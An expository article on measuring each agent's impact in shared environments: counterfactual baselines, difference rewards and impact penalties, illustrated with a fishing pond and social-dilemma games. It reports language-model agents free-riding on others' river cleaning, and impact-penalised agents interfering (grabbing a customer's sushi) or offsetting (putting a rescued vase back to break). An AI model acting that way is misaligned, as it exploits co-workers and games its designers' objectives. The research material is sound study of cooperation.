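# Measuring each agent's impact on a shared environment, and what it says about cooperation

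## Shared environments and the basic idea of an agent's impact

When several agents act in the same surroundings, what happens next depends on all of them. Per-agent impact is the difference between the state that resulted and the comparison state, which is the state that would have resulted without that agent's action. The agents can be robots, programs, language models or people. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2024), in *Environmental-Impact-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this quantity "environmental impact" and use it as the basis for EMuReL, a method for training agents to cooperate. "Environmental" here refers to the agents' shared surroundings, not ecology. In road traffic, one of their examples, a vehicle's impact can be the difference in congestion with and without it.

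### States, actions and the Markov game

The vocabulary comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of how several agents learn by trial and error in a shared world. In the textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), an environment is a physical or virtual world whose state changes over time as the agents in it act. The state describes that world at one moment. Each agent chooses an action, and all the agents' actions at that moment form the joint action. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its action, often a set of probabilities over the possible actions. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

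A Markov game, or stochastic game, consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a transition function T(s′ | s, a), and, for each agent, a set of actions and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state s′ when the current state is s and the agents' joint action is a. The Markov property is the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the joint action, not on how the environment reached that state.

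A pond with three fishers is a very small Markov game. The pond holds 100 fish. In one season, the first two fishers take 10 each and the third takes 30. The remaining stock then grows by 25%, up to a cap of 100. The state is the number of fish, the joint action is (10, 10, 30), and the next state is (100 − 50) × 1.25 = 62.5. Nothing in this example is random, so the transition function assigns probability 1 to that next state.

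The change in the stock from 100 to 62.5 is a result of the joint action as a whole. A record of this step contains the two states and the three catches, but not what the stock would have been if one catch had been different. We can calculate that for the pond because its growth rule is simple, but in most environments it is harder to work out. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which three robots gather apples. Each robot and each apple has a level, and robots standing next to an apple can lift it only if their levels add up to at least the apple's. In one step, all three robots try to collect, an apple disappears, and each robot receives a reward of 1. The robot on the left contributed nothing because its level was too low, and the two on the right could only have lifted the apple together. A learner that sees the states, the actions and the shared reward has no direct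 way to find this out, because it would need to know how levels and positions determine the result. The textbook term for this difficulty is multi-agent credit assignment, and solving it efficiently for large groups is still an open problem. Even this toy game has 216 possible joint actions at each step, since each of the three robots has six actions. Only one joint action is played, and a question about an agent's impact is about what would have happened under a different one.

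### Social dilemmas: Cleanup and Harvest

Knowing which agent did what becomes more important when the agents' interests diverge. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does so. Fisheries are a standard example. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) explain in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that individuals don't benefit from restraint there, because whoever takes one more unit keeps the gain while everyone shares the damage to the stock. In the pond, a fisher who catches one more fish gains that fish now, but the pond holds 1.25 fewer next season. If the three fishers would have split those equally, the fisher's own loss is about 0.42 fish.

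*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), in which language models harvest a shared stock, sets the limit of cooperation at the largest equal harvest that keeps the resource at full capacity, or as close to it as possible. For the pond, that limit is 20 fish a season, or 6⅔ for each fisher. All three fishers exceed it, the third by far the most. If they repeat their catches in a second season, 15.6 fish remain for the third season, and the pond is empty after a total catch of 115.6. Fishers who together keep to 20 a season pass that total in the sixth season and can go on fishing.

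Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) give a formal test for larger games in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They sort policies into cooperating and defecting ones and compare average payoffs as the number of cooperators varies. A game that plays out over many steps is a sequential social dilemma if it meets three conditions. Everyone must do better when all cooperate than when all defect. A cooperator must do better among cooperators than among defectors. Defecting must yield a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate (which the researchers call fear), when many others do (greed), or in both cases.

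Their two test games have become standard. Both take place on a grid, where an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field some distance from a river. At each time step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing when it covers 40% of the river. Each episode begins just past that point, so there are no apples to eat until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning gives no reward, and an agent can't collect apples while it is at the river. This is a public goods dilemma, in which individuals must give something up to provide a good that everyone uses. Agents that benefit from a shared good without helping to provide or preserve it are called free-riders.

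Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which the temptation is to use up something that already exists. There is no river. An apple regrows with a probability that depends on how many other apples remain within two cells of it, and where none remain, none ever grow back. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of these and other dilemmas, set lower regrowth rates than the earlier version:

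| Apples left nearby | Chance of regrowth per step, Hughes and colleagues | Chance of regrowth per step, Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selfishness has different effects in the two games. In the SocialJax experiments, a single defector in the open-field version of Harvest badly hurt everyone else, because it tended to take the last apple in a patch. In Cleanup, at least three cooperators have to work on the river before apples grow, and once enough of them do, another agent gains by staying in the field. Cleanup agents that learned only from their own rewards ended up with nothing. The return was about 970 when every agent received the whole group's reward, and highest, at about 1,780, when a companion's apple counted half as much as an agent's own. SocialJax attributes the weaker result under full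 sharing to the same credit assignment problem, in which an agent that receives the group's sum has trouble telling which of its own actions helped.

Perolat and colleagues observed the commons dilemma as their agents learned. At first the agents moved at random, and apples stayed plentiful. After roughly 900 episodes, the agents harvested so efficiently that they stripped the field about halfway through each episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. Yields recovered after the agents learned to hit one another with a beam that removes its target from the game for 25 steps, which left fewer agents harvesting at any time and let the apples last.

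Current language models have not solved either dilemma. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in extended versions of both games with hidden rules. Each team consisted of five copies of one model and played five trials of up to 400 steps. Every team exhausted the orchard in every trial, though Claude Opus 5.5 took much longer to do so. In the river game, nearly every team left the cleaning to fewer and fewer agents as the trials went on. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Each agent sees only its own apple rewards, so the researchers suspect that agents attribute good trials to harvesting and overlook the cleaning that made the apples grow.

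### Total reward and equality

Researchers usually summarise how a group fared with two numbers. Both start from an agent's return Rᵢ, the sum of the rewards it collected over an episode. Total reward, or collective return, adds up the returns of all N agents (some papers then divide by the number of time steps). Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality:

E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

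The double sum runs over every ordered pair of agents. E equals 1 when all agents earn the same and drops to 1/N when one agent earns everything. If each fish counts as a reward of 1, the fishers' total for the season is 50. The third fisher's catch differs by 20 from each of the other two, so the double sum is 80 and E is 1 − 80/300, or about 0.73.

The total and the equality score should be read together, since a group can be equal and poor. In the river game of *OpenSocialJax*, GPT-6-Sol teams shared their returns as evenly as Claude Opus 5.5 teams but earned far less. Both numbers measure rewards, and neither shows which agent changed the environment. If each fisher had taken 16⅔ fish, the total would again be 50 and equality would be a perfect 1, but the pond would still fall to 62.5. Over a long episode, the total does reflect the damage, because there are fewer and fewer fish to catch,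 but it still doesn't show who caused it. When five different models shared one river, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning and earned far less than it had among copies of itself, while the models that cleaned least gained the most.

To measure behaviour more directly, researchers add game-specific counts. Hughes and colleagues count the waste cells each player clears in Cleanup, and SocialJax records the apples remaining in Harvest. The designer must know beforehand which behaviour matters, and the counts can mislead. For example, some agents trained to be altruistic left apples for others, so the number of apples stayed high even though the group ate less.

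### The general form of impact

Per-agent impact does not require a list of good and bad actions. It compares two states:

impact of agent i = D( φ(actual next state), φ(comparison state) )

Here φ is a feature encoding, a function that turns a detailed state into a short list of numbers, and D is a measure of how far apart two such lists are. For the pond, φ can simply return the number of fish, and D can be the absolute difference. The comparison state comes from running the same growth rule with one fisher's catch taken out and the other two left as they were:

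| Fisher | Catch | Next stock without this fisher | Actual next stock | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | (100 − 40) × 1.25 = 75 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| Second | 10 | (100 − 40) × 1.25 = 75 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| Third | 30 | (100 − 20) × 1.25 = 100 | 62.5 | 37.5 |

The third fisher took three times as many fish as either of the others and has three times the impact. Impact is proportional to catch here because the cap never limits the stock, which reaches exactly 100 without the third fisher.

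The same with-and-without comparison also works on rewards, but an agent's contribution to the reward is a different quantity from its impact on the state, and the two can have opposite signs. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) credits each agent with the joint reward minus the reward the group would have obtained without that agent. A positive credit means that the agent helped, while zero or less means that it was redundant or harmful. If the joint reward is the total catch from one season at the pond, the third fisher earns a credit of 30, even though the same catch lowered the next stock by 37.5.

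The formula has a precedent in work on single agents. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted a robot to cross a room without breaking the vase in its path, and without a designer having to list every breakable object. They subtract a penalty from the agent's ordinary reward, r − β · d(s; s′), where s is the state reached, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the deviation between them and β weights the penalty. They mainly argue that the designer chooses the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and that either choice can cause problems. A badly chosen baseline can lead the agent to prevent changes it had no part in causing. A crude deviation measure can penalise one broken vase as heavily as a hundred.

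With several agents, measuring impact still requires four choices. The first is the baseline action, which replaces the agent's real action when computing the comparison state. The second is the set of features to compare. A count of fish, for example, ignores their age and size. The third is the measure of difference, which turns the gap between two sets of features into a number. This is trivial for a single count but harder for an image of a whole grid. The fourth is the time horizon, since a comparison after one season can give a different result from a comparison after five. The pond figures use removal as the baseline, the number of fish as the feature, absolute difference as the measure, and a single season as the time horizon.

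The baseline action is the least obvious of these. Albrecht and colleagues caution that it is generally unclear whether an environment has a suitable default action and what that action should be, even though "doing nothing" looks like a natural candidate.

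## What "without the agent's action" can mean

The third fisher's impact of 37.5 comes from comparing the actual pond with one in which that fisher caught nothing. Other replacements for the actual catch are just as easy to compute and give different figures. In each row of the table, one fisher's catch changes and the other two stay the same. The actual next stock is always 62.5. The "own average" row assumes the first fisher always takes 10 and the third takes 10 or 30 equally often. The "random" row assumes every catch from 0 to 30 is equally likely.

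| Baseline action | Stock in the comparison, first fisher | Impact, first fisher | Stock in the comparison, third fisher | Impact, third fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, or present and idle | 75 | 12.5 | 100 | 37.5 |
| Own average | 62.5 | 0 | 75 | 12.5 |
| Random catch | 56.25 | 6.25 | 81.25 | 18.75 |
| Customary share of 10 | 62.5 | 0 | 87.5 | 25 |
| Sustainable share of 6⅔ | 66.7 | 4.2 | 91.7 | 29.2 |

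The third fisher has the larger impact in every row. Whether the first fisher has any impact depends on the row, and we can't determine which row is right from the pond itself. In the random row, the first fisher left the pond fuller than the baseline would have, but an absolute difference doesn't show whether the pond ended up fuller or emptier.

### Absent, or present and idle

Comparing the outcome with a world where the agent is absent measures every effect of its presence, while comparing it with a world where the agent is idle measures only the effects of its actions. The two measures agree in the pond because a fisher who sits on the bank has no effect on the fish. On a grid, an idle agent still fills a cell that others must walk around, and Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi stress that eliminating an agent differs from leaving it in place with a "no operation" action. Work on single agents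 has used both baselines. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) notes that one early proposal used a world in which the system had never been deployed, while later work used one in which the system was switched on but did nothing.

Sometimes an agent's presence makes little difference. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) trained six agents in Harvest and noticed that one wandered around without harvesting. When they removed it from the map, the team's reward stayed at about 450 and the other five agents' contributions barely changed.

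In teams of language models, an agent's presence usually matters because agents read one another's messages. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show that when a designer measures an agent's value by deleting it, later agents receive an empty message, which they would rarely or never see in normal operation. The resulting credit includes a value for the agent's presence as well as the value of what it wrote. This extra amount is the same for every message the agent might have written at that point, so it doesn't change which message looks best. But it differs from one point in the workflow to the next, which distorts comparisons between agents, and running more trials doesn't reduce the extra amount.

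### The agent's own average

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid having to choose a default action. Their method, COMA, trains a team whose members all receive the same reward, and it compares each action with an average over what the agent might have done instead:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | τᵢ) · Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ))

Q(s, a) is the critic's learned estimate of the total future reward after joint action a in state s. The sum covers every action a′ᵢ open to agent i and weights each by its probability under the agent's policy πᵢ, given the agent's history of observations and actions, τᵢ. The other agents' actions, a₋ᵢ, stay fixed.

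If we use the next stock in place of Q, and the third fisher takes 10 or 30 equally often, the average next stock is 75. A catch of 30 then scores 62.5 − 75 = −12.5, and a catch of 10 scores 87.5 − 75 = +12.5, so the fisher learns to take smaller catches.

The average changes with the policy. In some earlier methods of this form, this made the agent's target depend on its policy and its policy depend on the target. COMA avoids this circularity because subtracting the average only reduces noise and does not change, in expectation, the direction in which the policy moves. The critic also needs little compute, since it takes the other agents' actions as input and returns one value for each action of agent i, rather than one for every joint action.

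Judging an agent's conduct against its own average would excuse any habitual overfisher. A fisher who always takes 30 has an average of 30, and so an impact of zero, while someone who takes 30 for the first time gets a bad score for the same damage. The comparison is reasonable in training, where the aim is to find out which of an agent's options work better than its usual behaviour.

### A random action, or a teammate's

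A random action is often not a neutral substitute for an agent's own action. Heuillet and colleagues tried replacing a missing agent's action with no action, a random action, or the action of a randomly chosen teammate. They scored agents by Shapley values, which average an agent's marginal contribution over all the orders in which agents could join the team. In Harvest, where the whole team earned about 450 reward units, the scores using no action differed from those using a teammate's action by 73.1 units on average. The gap between random and copied actions was only 20.5.

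The researchers attributed the large gap to the damage done by agents that move at random, which strip patches of apples that would otherwise have regrown. Most of the sampled teams contained such stand-ins, which lowered the reward and therefore the agents' scores. The researchers judged "do nothing" the most faithful of the three methods. A copied action probably does little better than a random one because it suited the teammate's position on the map, not the missing agent's. The agents' ranking was broadly consistent across the three methods, so the choice of method matters most to anyone using the size of a score.

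### A customary or fair share

In medicine and law, people usually compare an action with an alternative action rather than with doing nothing. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measure harm against a default action or policy that suits the case, such as a placebo for a drug or standard clinical practice for a negligent medical decision.

People can dispute such a default, and Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) treat this as an advantage of their definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. They define an event as causing harm if it causes an outcome worse than a default level, so people who disagree about harm may hold different defaults. In one of their examples, a system reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but misses an operable tumour in a patient who then dies. The patient's family and the hospital may agree that a human would probably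 have caught it. The family compares the death with what would have followed that diagnosis. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so only outcomes that could have occurred under that policy should count.

The fishers could have the same argument about whether the baseline should be ten fish, which is what two of the three take, or 6⅔, which is the share the pond can bear. The first fisher has no impact against the customary ten and an impact of 4.2 against the stricter 6⅔. A share baseline builds a norm into the measurement, so the figure depends on a judgement about what the fisher was entitled to take. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses a still stricter norm, comparing each robot with the best it could have done. In the pond, this gives the same figures as removing the fisher.

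### Wonderful life utility and the difference reward

For training agents, the choice of baseline matters much less than it does for judging them. Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, start from a world utility G, a number that rates how well the whole system did, and look for a score to give each agent so that agents pursuing their own scores also raise G. Their answer is the wonderful life utility:

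WLU(z) = G(z) − G(CL(z))

Here z is the complete record of the system, covering every agent at every time. CL(z) is the same record after the designer has "clamped" one agent's part, which means overwriting it with a fixed value, usually zero. The utility is named after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as if he had never existed.

The difference reward applies the same subtraction to a single step: r(s, a) − r(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)), where r is the team's reward and cᵢ is a default action for agent i. Agent i's action doesn't affect the second term, which depends only on the state, the other agents' actions and the fixed default. So if agent i raises its difference reward by changing its action, the team's reward rises by the same amount.

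Suppose the designer wants a full pond, so that G is the next stock. If the third fisher takes x fish, G is 1.25 × (80 − x). With removal as the default, the second term is 100, and a catch of 30 scores −37.5. With a default catch of 10, the second term is 87.5, and the same catch scores −25. In both cases, taking one fewer fish raises both the score and the stock by 1.25. The default shifts all of a fisher's possible scores by a constant, just as deleting a language model does in the analysis by Chen and colleagues, so it doesn't affect which catch is best. The clamping value can affect how well agents learn, but Wolpert and Tumer report that within wide ranges it doesn't change whether their approach works better than rewarding every agent with G.

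Using G as every agent's reward would also align the agents with the system, but it brings back the credit assignment problem. If the second fisher takes 20 fish instead of 10, the stock drops by a further 12.5, and with G as the reward, the third fisher's reward drops too. The third fisher's difference reward stays at −37.5, because the second fisher's extra catch lowers both terms of the difference equally.

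Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tested this in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* with 168 simulated agents that each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. In one version, a night with y guests is worth y·e^(−y/6), which peaks at six guests. If the agents spread out evenly, each night has 24 guests. Splitting a night's value equally then gives each guest about 0.018, so the reward is positive even on a badly overcrowded night. The wonderful life reward is about −0.058, because the night would be worth more with one guest fewer. Over 50 runs, agents given the wonderful life reward reached the best possible total, agents given the whole group's reward did worse, and agents given equal splits did worst.

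The guarantee covers only a change by one agent while the others stay as they are, so two guests who both move to a night with room for one can each follow a correct score and still make the week worse. It also applies only to a signed difference in G, not to an unsigned distance between states, because an agent rewarded for a large absolute change in the stock could score well by emptying the pond.

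### Clamping and re-running

Clamping edits a record without computing what would have happened, and the edited record may be one the system could never produce. In the bar problem, every guest must choose a night, but a clamped guest attends on none.

The difference becomes serious over several steps. Suppose the fishers repeat their catches for a second season, so that the stock falls from 100 to 62.5 to 15.6, and let G be the final stock. Clamping the third fisher's two catches to zero leaves the rest of the record unchanged, including the final stock of 15.6. The edited record breaks the growth rule, since a pond that lost only 20 of its 100 fish would have grown back to 100. Because G is 15.6 both before and after the edit, the fisher's utility is zero whatever the catch. The guarantee fails because the second term now depends on the fisher through the recorded stock.

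Wolpert and Tumer fix this by clamping the agent's whole effect set, which is everything in the record that its action influenced. In the pond, that includes the final stock, so the second term becomes zero and the third fisher's utility becomes 15.6. This equals G, so the incentive is right again, but all three fishers now get the same score. Re-running the growth rule for two seasons without the third fisher instead gives a final stock of 100 and an impact of 84.4. Clamping can thus give an agent the right incentive without measuring its impact. Wolpert and colleagues note that the comparison with a world where the agent "had never existed" holds only if the agent's absence would leave the rest of the system unaffected.

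The advantage of clamping is that the designer needs only the record and the formula for G, not a model of how the system works. In their simulated data networks, Wolpert and Tumer erased all traffic bound for the same destination in the same batch, without trying to trace where packets would have gone after a different routing decision. Even this crude clamp worked well. Routers that sent packets along ideal shortest paths had costs up to 32% higher per packet than routers that used the clamp.

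Re-running follows the system's own rules and lets the other agents respond, but it needs a system that someone can reset. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that a difference reward requires either a re-run or a model that approximates one. Each agent's comparison also needs its own simulation. Physical environments often can't be reset. Text-based teams are easier, since a designer can return to any point in the transcript, swap one message and let the team continue. Chen and colleagues call such a re-run exact if the transcript contains everything that affects what follows. Redrawing random components adds noise but no bias, but the re-run is no longer guaranteed to be exact if an unrecorded influence, such as an outside database, changes.

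They draw the replacement messages from the agent's own policy, as in COMA's average, and score each message against the mean result of the others. With four re-runs per message, their ranking of alternatives correlated at 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 re-runs. Two such reference rankings correlated at 0.73 with each other. A critic trained on the same runs reached only 0.29.

A re-run can misstate an agent's impact if its random events differ from those in the original run. Suppose the pond grows by 10% in bad seasons and 40% in good ones, and this season is bad, leaving 55 fish. Without the third fisher, the same bad season would leave 88 fish, an impact of 33. If the re-run happens to draw a good season, the stock reaches its cap of 100 and the impact appears to be 45. Reusing the original run's random draws avoids this error. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies this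 old simulation technique to credit assignment in language-model training.

Averaging over many draws also removes the noise, but it can hide who was affected. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both bring survival to 80%, so their average effects are identical. But the first treatment kills nobody, whereas 10% of all patients given the second die from it although they would have recovered untreated.

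### Inaction from the start or from the last step

When an agent acts many times, the designer must also decide where the comparison branches off from what actually happened. Krakovna and colleagues examined this choice for a single agent that is penalized for its impact, and found that each of the simple options gave the agent a reason to behave badly.

Comparing the present with the starting state uses no counterfactual, and it attributes changes that others make to the agent. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating is irreversible, so an agent that must keep the world close to its starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. Preventing others' changes in this way is called interference.

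Comparing with inaction from the start removes that reason, because the customer also eats if the agent never acts. But it creates a different problem, called offsetting. In another environment, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a lasting deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

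Stepwise inaction branches off at the last step and compares each action with doing nothing at that moment only. The agent is penalized once for each change, so the penalty gives it no reason to undo the change later, even when undoing it would be useful. Effects that arrive after the step ends need separate treatment. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. If the penalty counts future effects, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't remove that penalty.

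The pond has a similar case. Suppose the third fisher takes 30 fish in the first season and returns 10 in the second, while the others take 10 each in both seasons. The stock ends at 65.6. Measured from the start, the return helps, because it cuts the gap to the pond without the third fisher from 46.9 to 34.4. Measured from the last step, the return counts as a new impact of 12.5, the same as catching another 10 fish would have.

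Both versions assume that doing nothing is harmless. Lindner and colleagues object that a car whose driver does nothing on a highway will probably crash. Beckers and colleagues describe an autonomous car that meets a stationary vehicle, has no time to hand over control, and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Inaction would have injured both drivers far more severely, so compared with inaction, the car helped. Bob thinks he could have swerved around the stationary vehicle, so he considers himself harmed.

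Idleness is a poor baseline for social dilemmas for the same reason. In Cleanup, an agent that stands still while waste fills the river has, by definition, no impact compared with doing nothing, even though the river is dirtier than if the agent had done a fair share of the cleaning. Free-riding by omission shows up only if the baseline includes the duty that the agent neglected.

A heavy penalty on impact can also make an agent idle. Lindner and colleagues argue that in an environment where small disturbances grow, even ordinary movement leads to a state very different from the one inaction would have produced. The agent then either stops acting or the penalty has to be so weak that it no longer prevents real damage.

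### Four interventions on language-model teams

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, measured how much the choice of baseline matters in practice. They built teams of four to six language-model agents for planning, office work, web research and programming, and scored each agent by how the team's success changed under one of four interventions:

- **Removal:** they took the agent out and ran the team without it.
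- **Imagined removal:** a language model estimated how the team would have done without the agent, with no new run.
- **Model replacement:** the agent kept its role, instructions and tools, but ran on GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-5.4.
- **Prompt optimisation:** the agent kept its model and role but received improved instructions.

Model replacement is close to the customary-share baseline, since a substitute fills the agent's role. The results differed most in centralised teams, where an orchestrator hands out tasks and assembles the answer. The researchers scored how evenly credit was spread, from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all get equal amounts). On the planning tasks, centralised teams scored 0.58 under removal, 0.93 under model replacement and 0.81 under prompt optimisation. A team can hardly function without its orchestrator, so removal gives the orchestrator a large share of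 the credit, which reflects the need for someone in the role more than the quality of this particular agent.

Imagined removal used about 410,000 tokens on the planning tasks, against 2.17 million for real removal, but it was unreliable. Lu and colleagues compared the judges' estimates with real runs for every possible partial team. In the table, the first figure in each cell is R², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The second is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge puts the partial teams in the right order.

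| Team structure | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | −17.90 / 0.18 | 0.38 / 0.47 | −0.77 / 0.43 | −1.05 / 0.47 |
| Peer-to-peer | −10.21 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.72 | −1.12 / 0.56 | −2.03 / 0.52 |
| Centralised | −39.48 / 0.67 | −15.61 / 0.74 | −21.46 / 0.69 | −11.93 / 0.80 |
| Hybrid | −7.79 / −0.06 | −2.16 / −0.08 | −2.16 / 0.01 | −0.99 / 0.14 |

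Only GPT-5-mini did better than guessing the average, and only for two of the four team structures. In centralised teams, the judges could tell fairly well which partial teams were better, but badly misjudged how well those teams would do. On individual tasks, they were wrong in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly by predicting success where the partial team failed. GPT-5.4 was no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini and overestimated more. Standard techniques for improving judges didn't reliably help.

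The scores are most useful when they measure the kind of change the designer is considering. A designer choosing one agent's instructions to improve could pick the agent whose removal changes the result most. Teams improved this way succeeded on 44.2% of tasks on average, but success rose to 48.0% when Lu and colleagues instead chose the agent by the measured effect of better instructions. In a medical advice team, giving three agents a different model raised the team's ethics score by 4 percentage points and preserved its diagnostic accuracy, while removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

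The 48.0% figure comes from leave-one-out impact, which changes one agent at a time and leaves the rest of the team as it is. Choosing the agent by Shapley value gave 49.1%, but Shapley values require runs with many different partial teams. For prompt optimisation, leave-one-out used 79% fewer tokens. Across the four benchmarks, methods that test many combinations used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many resources as leave-one-out, and its rankings correlated with Shapley rankings at 0.66 to 0.82 on average, depending on the intervention. The correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50 on the office tasks, where two agents had the same role. Changing either one made little difference while the other was still there, so their leave-one-out scores were close to zero, although each was useful in a smaller team.

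## Which features of the state count and how change is measured

The pond figures so far have compared only the size of the stock. Most states have many parts, and a measure that counts every part equally can rank agents badly. In Harvest, drawn with one pixel per grid cell, an agent that steps onto bare ground changes two pixels compared with standing still, the one it left and the one it entered. An agent that steps onto the last apple in a patch also changes only two, although no apple will ever grow there again. If the first agent takes ten such steps and the second stops after one, the measure gives the first a total of twenty changed pixels, against two for the agent that ended the patch.

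Images also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the agents. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, point out that an agent rewarded for encountering things it can't predict might watch leaves moving in a breeze forever. Similarly, if the comparison state comes from a re-run with different wind, every leaf in a different place adds to the agent's measured impact.

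Describing the state in more detail makes it harder to tell which changes matter. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) points out that anything an agent does or leaves undone rearranges particles, and that the differences grow with time. Looking only at large objects doesn't solve the problem either. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of impact measures, retells a thought experiment in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. The designer has to decide which changes matter, because physics doesn't determine that.

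### Features chosen by hand

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world with millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI has low impact if the probabilities of these values are nearly the same whether or not anyone switched it on. Few of the quantities matter much in themselves, but they hope an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them.

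The features exclude quantities tied too closely to the AI's own presence, such as its electricity consumption, which always differs between the cases with and without the AI. An agent's own position on a grid is also unsuitable because removing the agent would always register as an impact, even if the agent did nothing.

One solution is to measure change only in the other agents. MAGIC, a training method by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), replaces one agent's action with several alternatives, predicts how the situation would develop after each, and measures the difference only in features of the agent's teammates. In Harvest, an agent that stripped a remote patch would therefore score zero unless the loss changed what a teammate did within the predicted period. Measuring features of the shared resource would detect the damage, but the designer would have to know which resource matters and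 how to describe it.

### Learned features and weights

Pathak and colleagues train a neural network to choose the features. An encoder turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second part of the network, the inverse model, takes the lists for two consecutive states and predicts which action the agent took between them. Leaves in the wind don't help predict the action, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them. In the paper's experiments, the encoder reduced each input from 7,056 numbers (four greyscale frames of 42 × 42 pixels) to 288.

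EMuReL uses a multi-agent version of this encoder. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi argue that, with this encoder, an agent in Cleanup has the smallest impact when it only moves, a larger one when it collects an apple, and the largest when it cleans the river. That order depends on the encoder keeping apples and waste among its features, which the inverse model alone doesn't guarantee. The inverse model filters out what actions don't affect, but it can also drop effects that aren't needed to identify the action. For example, the agent's position before and after a step is enough to identify "move left", so the encoder could ignore an apple the agent collected on the way.

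Another option is to keep all the numbers in the state and weight them. Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this in LEICA, a method for training teams in simulated battles against opponents whose tactics vary. The numbers include each unit's position and health. LEICA considers those that the team's actions change directly and computes two scores for each:

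- **Influence:** how much a small change in the number alters the predicted later response of the opponents.
- **Value:** how much such a change alters the critic's estimate of the team's future reward.

Each feature's weight combines its influence and value scores. Influence counts more early in training, and value counts more later. An agent's impact is the weighted sum of the changes its action is predicted to cause, minus the average change under its own policy. In a battle of three units against six, the largest weights moved from the allies' positions to the enemies' health during training.

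Using both scores worked better than using either one. Against tactics they hadn't met in training, the teams won 40.2% of battles with influence alone, 37.1% with value alone and 56.5% with the full schedule. However, the value score assumes that the agents share one goal. The three fishers each want their own catch, so the same change in the pond would have a different weight for each.

### The influence scope

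Before measuring how much an agent changed, a designer can ask which parts of the state it is able to change at all. Han, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Credit Assignment and Focused Exploration for Sparse-reward Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this set the agent's influence scope. They define it first for a single action aᵢ of agent i:

D(aᵢ) = { k : I(Δsᵏ; aᵢ | a₋ᵢ) > δ }

Here Δsᵏ is the change in the k-th number in the state over one step, a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, and δ is a threshold. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An agent's scope combines the scopes of all its actions.

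Suppose the pond's state consists of the stock and the water temperature. Each trial starts with 100 fish. The first two fishers take 10 each, and the third tosses a coin to decide whether to take 10 or 30. The stock then falls by either 12.5 or 37.5, depending on the third fisher's catch. That catch therefore gives one bit of information about the change in stock and none about the temperature, so only the stock is in the third fisher's scope.

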